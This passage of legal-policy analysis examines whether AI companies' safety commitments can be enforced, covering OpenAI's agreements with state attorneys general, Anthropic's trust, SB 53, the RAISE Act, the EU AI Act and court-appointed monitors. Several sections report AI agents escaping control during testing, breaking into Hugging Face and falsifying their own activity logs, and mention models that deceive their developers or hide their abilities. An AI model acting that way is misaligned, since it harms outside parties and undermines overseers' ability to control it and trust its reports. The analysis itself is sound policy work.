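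Under the mission-only rule in paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond the balancing that Delaware law normally requires of a public benefit corporation. OpenAI had to put the rule in OpenAI Group's certificate, where it limits the directors directly.

But the rule is about what directors think, and they can reach the same decision for a permitted reason or a forbidden one. If they approved a release a week before a rival's launch, the minutes would be unlikely to record that they did it for the money. They could also dispute whether a decision was a safety issue. Every decision the safety committee makes counts as one, so management has some incentive not to send it borderline questions. Lobbying against a safety law might not count, and Not For Private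 Gain regretted that the rule did not expressly cover it.

The nonprofit's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors looks like the strongest in the document, but mostly the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would usually have to discipline themselves. Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. That threat is fairly remote, because if the nonprofit voted its 26 percent against removal, they would need about nine-tenths of all the other shares.

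They also face a financial temptation. The nonprofit holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would favour speed when the public needed caution. The mission-only rule forbids the safety committee to consider the warrant, but again a court would struggle to establish that the committee had done so.

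### Promises too loose to order

Paragraph 12 says that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The easiest way to comply would be to keep two minor safeguards and drop the rest, since two are enough to count as "measures". "Others" could be anyone. The promise sets no level of protection or deadline and doesn't require OpenAI to produce any evidence, so a judge who ordered OpenAI to obey it would be repeating the contract's words.

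In paragraph 6, the nonprofit's board promises to make the nonprofit carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with its certificate. Repeating the mission clause in a contract gives Bonta a second legal basis for suing, but a court order in those words would be too vague, like the one in the Philadelphia dockers' case. The "robust" governance guidelines in paragraph 16 are not much better defined.

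Two other paragraphs start with equally vague words but specify who interprets them. Under paragraph 13, OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the nonprofit "reasonably requires". If they disagree, the nonprofit board's view prevails, so a judge would only need to establish what the board had decided. This would be a good solution if the two boards had different members.

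Paragraph 15 uses the same technique badly. It requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but leaves this to "the determination of the PBC Board". The board therefore judges its own members' independence, and a court could probably intervene only if the board's decision was indefensible.

### Delaware's conditions

Jennings issued a statement of no objection, conditional on OpenAI's commitments, instead of signing a similar memorandum. The Delaware Department of Justice's list of commitments largely matches Bonta's. It includes the same safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, and the same mission-only rule, but not the promise about Californian headquarters.

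Small differences in wording could matter in court. California has OpenAI Group publish the Charter, while Delaware's summary describes it as "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out the mission. Using the principles is a bigger commitment than publishing them, but much harder to enforce. Delaware, at least, seems to have taken the commitment seriously, since an attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", according to Not For Private Gain.

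Delaware's version of the promise about directors is better. It gives the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, including the committee chair, who are not on OpenAI Group's board. California's paragraph 14 says that "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, in which case OpenAI could comply only by taking an existing director off OpenAI Group's board, or someone who is a director when the year ends, in which case a new recruit would qualify.

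### The first year

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined the nonprofit's board as a new director. He meets Delaware's condition and probably California's, since even OpenAI's critics read paragraph 14 as allowing a new director. Bonta does not appear to have taken the stricter reading. If he had wanted existing directors to give up one of their seats, he would have needed to say so more clearly.

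The critics' fullest complaint is the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published around the first anniversary. On board governance, it says OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, including two finance executives who joined in July 2026. The page also lists directors' personal interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

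These facts support the worry about paragraph 15, but they do not by themselves prove the "pattern of self-dealing" the page alleges. Whether there was such a pattern would depend on who approved each deal and whether the terms were fair.

Other parts of the report card are less reliable:

- It says OpenAI acted "at the last minute", about six weeks before the deadline. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so Christiano joined seven weeks early.
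- It says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly. No paragraph does. Not For Private Gain had asked for this as a sign of good faith.
- It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission. That change was in a tax return, which does not set the nonprofit's legal purpose.
- It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but then spreads the four closures over roughly two years, so some must have come earlier.

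OpenAI does not seem to have answered the report card. It could fairly reply that it was asked for one more separate director and supplied one. "Intent" is also a weak basis for complaining about a negotiated number. If Bonta and Jennings had wanted a mostly separate board, they could have asked for six separate directors instead of two, though OpenAI might well have refused.

Outsiders can only partly judge the rest of the first year. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the first yearly report, whether the regular meetings took place, or whether the nonprofit ever gave 21 days' notice. Neither side has to tell the public about meetings or notices. In spring 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI urged Bonta to check whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments and to reopen the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to a press release from the Economic Security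 Project. A sentence in the agreement requiring a yearly public list of meetings and notices would have met the first of these requests.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face, though apparently not over the memorandum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

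Bonta relies on two bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and he says OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of failing to do the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, a safety plan on its website. So a voluntary plan can have legal consequences even if the company never promised it to anyone in particular.

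The deception claim is limited because a company could comply with an order against deception either by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. The other claim is public nuisance, which means something that endangers or interferes with the community at large. A court can order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance, which lawyers call abatement, and OpenAI could not comply with that order just by changing its public statements.

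Bonta also wants an injunction, the profits from the practices he complains of, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, the total could be enormous. As in Musk's case, some of the money might come from the charity, whose beneficiaries the attorney general is supposed to protect.

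OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and dealt constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint describes those dealings very differently. Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

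If that is true, the information clause in the memorandum did not help him much. Paragraph 18 promises "timely information" about OpenAI's operations before the regular meetings, but lists no documents and sets no deadline. An attorney general who wants test records will do better with a subpoena, which a court can enforce.

The complaint's title page cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, and the news accounts mention no claim for breach of charitable trust or of the memorandum. But in the opening paragraphs, Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is very close to saying that its directors broke the mission-only rule.

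His choice suggests that his lawyers found the ordinary claims easier. The lawyers can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, without proving what any director was thinking. The statute also carries penalties, which the memorandum lacks. It is also hard to find a definite promise in the memorandum that the July incident broke.

But the choice does not prove that Bonta thinks the memorandum is unenforceable. An unfair-competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws, so charity law could still enter the case. He can also ask to add claims later, and paragraph 28 of the memorandum reserves all his rights. The reason may even be organisational, since the lawyer who signed the memorandum for him is not among the eight listed under his name on the complaint's title page.

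Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same statute. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had also signed Not For Private Gain's assessment of the memorandum. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) illustrates an advantage of general law, which applies even to developers that have no charity and have signed no agreement. The complaint is weak evidence about the memorandum's usefulness, because private groups are not parties to the memorandum and could not sue to enforce it.

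If Bonta wins, an injunction to test models with "adequate safeguards" would face the objections that defeated the FTC in the LabMD case. He would do better to ask for particular measures, perhaps starting with the monitoring that OpenAI had already described in its framework.

Delaware is also investigating. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which is a demand for information, not an accusation. Both of OpenAI's corporations are incorporated in Delaware, and Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, so she is well placed to ask whether the directors neglected the mission. She told the Financial Times in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

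### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who will take the mission seriously, and no state official is involved. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who had helped draft the Trust's founding terms, described them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust holds a special class of shares (Class T) that have very little financial value. Its five trustees use the shares to elect directors, at first one out of five and later a majority.

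The trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial stake in the company, and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The newest trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, the trustees can generally remove the Class T directors as well as elect them, so they can act against a director who ignores the mission without proving anything to a judge. They may also ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, though it can refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must warn them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to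 someone else. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees have no power under the published terms to halt a release, so they would have to work through the directors.

A majority also helps only if the seats are full. In early October the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one had been vacant since May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties, so the Trust's side would have lost if the two groups had split. The securities filing describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" board members, a count that includes empty seats. A deadline for filling vacancies would close this gap.

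Legally, the Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim and has no particular beneficiaries. The bishop of Durham's gift failed in 1804 partly because nobody could ask a court to enforce it. A Delaware statute avoids this problem by letting a trust agreement name the people who may enforce the trust. Anthropic's agreement names the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

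If the trustees neglected humanity's interests, the only parties clearly entitled to sue them would be the company they are supposed to watch and the investors whose interests they are supposed to balance. Some stockholders may care a great deal about AI safety, but a stockholder is at least as likely to sue the trustees for being too cautious. The attorney general's power over charities probably does not help, because the Trust is not set up as a charity. OpenAI's arrangement is clearly stronger here, because two public officials can hold its nonprofit to account, one of them under a contract.

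The rules for changing the Trust raise a similar doubt. Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change. The trustees could agree to it with the stockholders. They could also agree to it with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so this route should now be closed. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would grow over time.

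The lawyers called the last route a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treated it as a reason to doubt that the Trust could restrain stockholders at all. How serious the danger is depends on the size of the majority required, which the 2023 description does not give. loops found no such override in the certificate that Anthropic amended in September 2026, which requires the Trust's consent to convert the Class T shares into ordinary ones. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at that point.

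The founders' voting power makes the arithmetic more important. According to Anthropic's October filing, a company belonging to the seven founders would receive, just before the share sale, a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. If stockholders could override the trustees with 75 percent of all votes (an invented figure) and the founders' share counted, the founders would need only half of everyone else's votes to do it, and nobody could do it without them. The Trust's security would then depend largely on the founders. An evaluator should find out the real percentage, and whether the founders' share counts towards it, before giving the Trust much weight.

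## Writing the duty into regulation

OpenAI negotiated the duties in its agreement with California, and Anthropic designed its own trust. A legislature can impose duties on developers that would never have agreed to them, and it can assign an official to enforce them. But legislators like broad wording as much as founders do. A statute requiring a regulator to "ensure that advanced AI is safe" might bind nobody, because American courts have several times refused to enforce similar public mandates.

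### Three mandates that courts would not enforce

Federal law requires the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the public land in the American West, to keep potential wilderness areas suitable for preservation as wilderness. Conservation groups said the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage such land in Utah, and they asked a court to enforce this duty. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously refused.

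A court can compel a federal agency to act when the agency has unlawfully failed to. Justice Scalia held that this power covers only a discrete act that the law requires. The bureau had to protect the land, but the statute let it choose how. A judge who ordered general compliance would end up deciding whether the bureau had closed enough trails, "injecting the judge into day-to-day agency management". Scalia contrasted this with a 1996 statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain rules. If the commission missed the deadline, a court could order it to issue the rules, but could not dictate their contents.

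A legislator who wants an AI regulator to act should therefore write the specific action and its deadline into the statute. A court could enforce "the agency shall publish a list of required tests by 1 March each year". The list might still be weak, because the court can't choose the tests. The statute should therefore also name the dangers the list must cover.

*Suter v. Artist M.* (1992) concerned a federal law that gave states money for foster care if they adopted a plan promising "reasonable efforts" to keep children with their families or return them home. Children in Illinois sued because the state was slow to give them caseworkers, and the trial judge ordered it to assign one within three working days. The Supreme Court overturned the order by seven votes to two, holding that the children had no right to sue. Congress had given no guidance on how to measure reasonable efforts, and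 the federal government could already withhold money from a state that neglected its plan.

The judge's three-day rule was clear, but the statute contained nothing to derive it from. Two years before *Suter*, the Court had let Virginia hospitals sue over a duty to pay them "reasonable and adequate" rates. In *Suter*, it explained that the hospitals' statute and regulations had listed factors for setting those rates. The Court has since repudiated letting plaintiffs sue as easily as the hospitals did, so a drafter should state expressly who may go to court. Listing factors is still a good way to make a word like "reasonable" usable.

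The 21 young claimants in *Juliana v. United States* wanted a much bigger order, one requiring a national plan to phase out fossil-fuel emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that climate change was injuring some of them, but held by two votes to one that a court could not provide the remedy. The claimants had suggested that the judge could order a plan and leave its contents to the government. The majority replied that a judge would then have to decide whether the plan was good enough, and keep deciding for decades. Judge Staton, dissenting, pointed out that courts had taken on a similarly open-ended task when they desegregated schools.

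British judges have done some of what the *Juliana* majority thought impossible, because Parliament had told them what to check. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to set carbon budgets and report on how they will meet them. In July 2022 the High Court found that the government's report lacked information the Act required about how its policies would add up to the necessary emissions cuts. The court gave the minister until the end of March 2023 to produce another report, but did not choose any policies. A law requiring a national AI safety plan could likewise list what the plan must contain and name the body that approves it.

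*Norton*, *Suter* and *Juliana* were all suits against governments. A regulator that sues a company does not face the same obstacles, and the FTC has enforced a ban on "unfair" practices for decades. But a regulator's order still has to be specific enough for the company to follow. In *LabMD*, an appeals court vacated an FTC order because it was too vague to enforce.

### What three AI laws require

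California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties do not seem to have changed since. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature rewrote it a few months later to resemble California's law. The European Union's AI Act has regulated general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties for these models in place.

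The table sets out the main terms. The Californian column follows National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; power to fine from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same developers, with an exemption for university research | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market; heavier duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
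| What they publish | A report on each new model by the day of release; large developers also publish a safety framework | A safety framework and reports on models | A summary of the training data; most safety documents go only to the regulator |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident happened | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
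| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, 3 percent is $600 million. California would have to prove 600 violations and win the maximum penalty for each to collect that much.

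The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and details the Act's broad duties. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must find another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health.

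All three laws mix duties that a clerk could check with duties that would need expert witnesses.

| Law | Exact | Open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish the model report by release; review the framework every year; report incidents on time; keep redacted text for five years | Make statements about risk that are "reasonable under the circumstances"; send risk summaries on a "reasonable schedule"; redact only what is "necessary" |
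| RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours; publish a framework | Decide whether an event is serious enough to count; describe how the company handles catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has crossed the computing threshold; meet the Code's deadlines, for companies that signed | Provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity; test with methods that reflect the "state of the art"; keep risks "acceptable", under the Code |

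Loose wording can weaken a duty that looks exact. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must do this every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. A company could propose yearly summaries and argue that this schedule was reasonable, but it might then replace a model before the summary covering it was due.

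The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This was the bill's broadest duty and the only part that could directly stop a dangerous release. It was also the hardest to enforce, because each side would have produced experts on what was unreasonable. The legislature later dropped it, and the rewritten Act relies on publication and reporting instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's approach, found that the bills with the most ambitious rules failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. So legislators may find it easiest to pass exact duties that companies already perform.

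### Making a company keep to its own framework

SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework legally binding. The section reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework. Under a separate section, a developer that fails to comply with its framework violates the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the framework or that the company promised it to anyone in particular.

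*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind this. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and lets public bodies check their claims, as with food-safety plans.

But the law sets no minimum standards for the framework. It lists subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Suppose one company writes that it will run eight named tests before every release, and another writes that it will run "such tests as its experts consider appropriate". If both skip a test, only the first has clearly broken the law, so a careful lawyer would advise it to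 adopt the second company's wording.

Scalia foresaw this problem in *Norton*. The conservation groups had also tried to enforce the bureau's own land-use plan, which said the bureau would monitor off-road vehicles. He refused, partly because enforcing such plans would predictably lead to "much vaguer plans from BLM in the future".

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and said its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. California could probably penalise a breach of the framework but not of the policy, even where the policy promised more. In February 2026 the company dropped the policy's pledge to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. It mainly blamed competition from developers that had made no such pledge, so the change is poor evidence that SB 53 makes companies promise less.

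A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification, which may embarrass it in front of staff and customers. But it has 30 days after the change to do so, and may have released a model by then. A legislature could require the notice before the change takes effect, and could set minimum tests that every framework must include. California may be moving towards a minimum. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), dated 18 November, announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

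### The enforcement record

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been announced so far, and the best-known allegation has no reported outcome.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model did not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified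 the point in the safety report released with the model.

The dispute is over who should bear the consequences when a company's own rule is unclear. American courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, in the defendant's favour. SB 53 does not settle which approach applies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the statute excuses some false statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

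OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. Even a judge who accepted OpenAI's reading would have to decide whether this evidence was enough. The framework could have avoided both arguments by requiring the safeguards unless a named test rules out long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

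xAI escaped a similar test of the law only because of timing. It published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of the policy's terms (Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*). SB 53 was not yet in force.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different weakness, the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and the deception materially increases the risk of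 catastrophe.

The state's reading is open to question. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, and outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. But a reporting duty should not depend on that kind of argument. Although the definition was exact enough for an official to apply, it left out the most serious public loss of control so far. A better definition would have covered near misses, for example by requiring a report whenever a model gets into a computer system without permission.

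New York's law largely follows California's definitions, so its shorter deadline might not have helped. The EU's Code is more promising because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from injuries, although OpenAI could argue that the duty doesn't cover a model it was still testing. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August, and does not appear to have done so yet.

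Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Meanwhile, officials have turned to older, broader laws. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy statutes, and California's November lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. These laws are much vaguer than SB 53, but they cover events that nobody foresaw, and courts have spent decades working out what they mean. A legislature that passes a precise AI statute should therefore say that the statute does not displace these older laws.

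### Promises without a statute

Before these laws existed, the White House relied on voluntary commitments, and 16 companies accepted a list of eight between July 2023 and July 2024. Some named an activity, such as testing models before release, and others resembled a mission clause, such as helping to address "society's greatest challenges".

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on this and the other five averaged about 54 percent, for an overall average of 17 percent.

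The study suggests that companies often produce no proof when a promise doesn't specify what proof they must provide. It doesn't show that companies keep specific promises more often than vague ones. A company can easily satisfy a commitment to help with society's challenges by pointing to one medical project, so a high score on a vague promise may not mean much. The researchers could also score only what they could see, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues recommended more fully specified commitments and disclosures that outsiders can verify.

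An exact deadline at least makes failure visible. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and the research group METR later counted 12 developers with a published policy. xAI released a draft on time and said it would revise it within three months, but took about six. Outsiders could see the delay, but xAI faced no penalty for it.

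The federal government chose voluntary commitments again in 2026. At the end of September, OpenAI and other developers agreed to a nonbinding White House framework that includes stronger internal oversight and independent auditing. Duball reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated the preliminary version and called the result "a start". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the developers would have to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, a company could probably hire one friendly firm to examine one product and claim to have kept the promise of independent auditing.

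The framework provides no penalty, but if a company falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its models, the FTC could treat that as deception. The agency was reportedly stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers that week.

### Keeping exact rules up to date

The usual objection to exact rules is that they quickly become outdated. This is already happening with SB 53, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly fall below the law's computing threshold. Anthropic remains a "frontier developer" if it has ever trained a model above the threshold, but it doesn't have to publish a report on a new model below it, however capable that model is.

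One reply is to let an agency update the details, which the three laws do to very different degrees. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new office can make rules. The European Commission can change the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Code is due for review at least every two years.

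An agency with this power can also weaken a rule or do nothing. A yearly deadline for a decision helps prevent inaction, for the reason Scalia gave in *Norton*, and a duty to publish reasons makes it harder to weaken a rule unnoticed. Congress should also state plainly that the agency may define the term. Federal courts stopped deferring in 2024 to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is unclear.

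Smaller developers also complain that each revision tends to add costs. OpenAI proposed a stronger SB 53 in August 2026. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that the proposal could give established companies a regulatory "moat" against newer ones. For now, the $500 million revenue threshold spares most start-ups the heaviest duties, so the objection would be stronger if an agency could lower that figure without a vote.

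Another reply is to give each rule an expiry date so that legislators have to review it, but they may not act in time. America's security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them, and federal inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites. A list of required AI tests could likewise expire during a political deadlock. The drafter can instead keep the old list in force until the agency replaces it, and set a deadline for the agency to decide whether to do so. If the agency missed the deadline, a court could order it to decide.

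## Choosing a monitor and the consequence of breach

Even an exact promise requires someone to check whether the company is keeping it, and a consequence if it isn't. Lord Hoffmann feared that a judge would have to do the checking, in one hearing after another. A monitor takes over most of that work. It gathers the facts, tells the company what looks wrong and gives it time to fix the problem, so the judge hears only the remaining disputes.

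The best evidence that this can work comes from the American antitrust case against Microsoft. From 2002 Microsoft had to give other companies the technical information that their servers needed to work with Windows. A committee of experts checked the documents and recorded thousands of faults, too many for a judge to hold hearings about network protocols on each one. The committee gave Microsoft seven days to deal with a high-priority fault and 17 for a medium one, according to *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

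A monitor can't make a vague order enforceable, though. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, decided to set up a similar committee. In the same opinion, reprinted by Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, he refused to ban Google from retaliating against other companies or circumventing his order, because such bans were too vague for Rule 65(d). Yet his final judgment requires the committee to report any sign that Google is trying to circumvent the judgment's "intended purposes". Nobody can go to prison over a report, so the wording that triggers one can be looser. A drafter could likewise have a monitor report anything that seems to undermine an AI company's mission, and attach penalties only to precisely worded duties.

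### Four kinds of monitor

| | Independence | Expertise | Access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Free of the company's control, but open to lobbying and political pressure | Struggles to match industry salaries | Legal power to demand records | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry |
| Hired auditor | Weak if the company chooses the auditor | Can be high | Whatever the contract allows | The company |
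| Court-appointed committee | Strong, if the company can't choose a majority | High, and it can hire staff | Employees, systems and source code | The company, and it is expensive |
| Board committee | Members owe their duties to the company | Depends on a few part-time directors | Broad on paper, but mostly through management | The company, and it is cheap |

An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to report favorably, because it wants to be hired again. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory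 met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most, but all of them are easy to copy. For example, an AI company could pay into a fund from which a state official hires its evaluators.

Regulators can also become too close to a company. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that this had created conflicts of interest and weakened the regulator's oversight. An AI regulator that can't afford its own engineers will be tempted to delegate in the same way.

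The Microsoft case also produced a board committee, under a separate judgment for states that refused to join the settlement. That judgment, Microsoft (2002), imposed nearly the same duties but used a different monitor. It required the company to create a compliance committee of at least three directors, none of them a present or former employee. This rule made the members independent of management but didn't ensure that they understood software. These states later used their own technical expert, who worked closely with the settlement's committee, so they evidently wanted more information than the directors could provide. OpenAI's safety committee would need similar technical help.

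### The Microsoft and Google committees

The table compares the committees' terms in two *Final Judgments* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, one on Microsoft (2002) and one on Google (2025).

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three: the plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose one, and those two chose the third | Five: the federal government, a group of states and Google chose one each, and those three chose the others |
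| Work for the company or its rivals | None in the year before or the two years after | None in the six months before or the year after |
| Access | Employees, documents, systems and source code, with an office on Microsoft's campus | Employees, documents, systems, source code and algorithms |
| Reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six |
| Findings as evidence | Not allowed | Allowed in proceedings to enforce the judgment |
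| Length | Five years, plus up to two more for wilful and systematic violations | Six years, and the plaintiffs can ask for at least four more if Google broke the judgment |

The rule on evidence makes a big difference. If Microsoft had defied its committee, the plaintiffs would have had to prove the violation again with other witnesses. Google's plaintiffs can give the judge the committee's report. A judge may give a disputed report less weight because Google can't make the members testify, but the plaintiffs still start from a much better position than Microsoft's would have.

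The payment terms are worth copying too. Google has ten days to object to a bill, must put the disputed amount in escrow, and must prove that the charge is unreasonable. Failing to pay promptly violates the judgment. Without terms like these, a company could slow its monitor down by disputing invoices.

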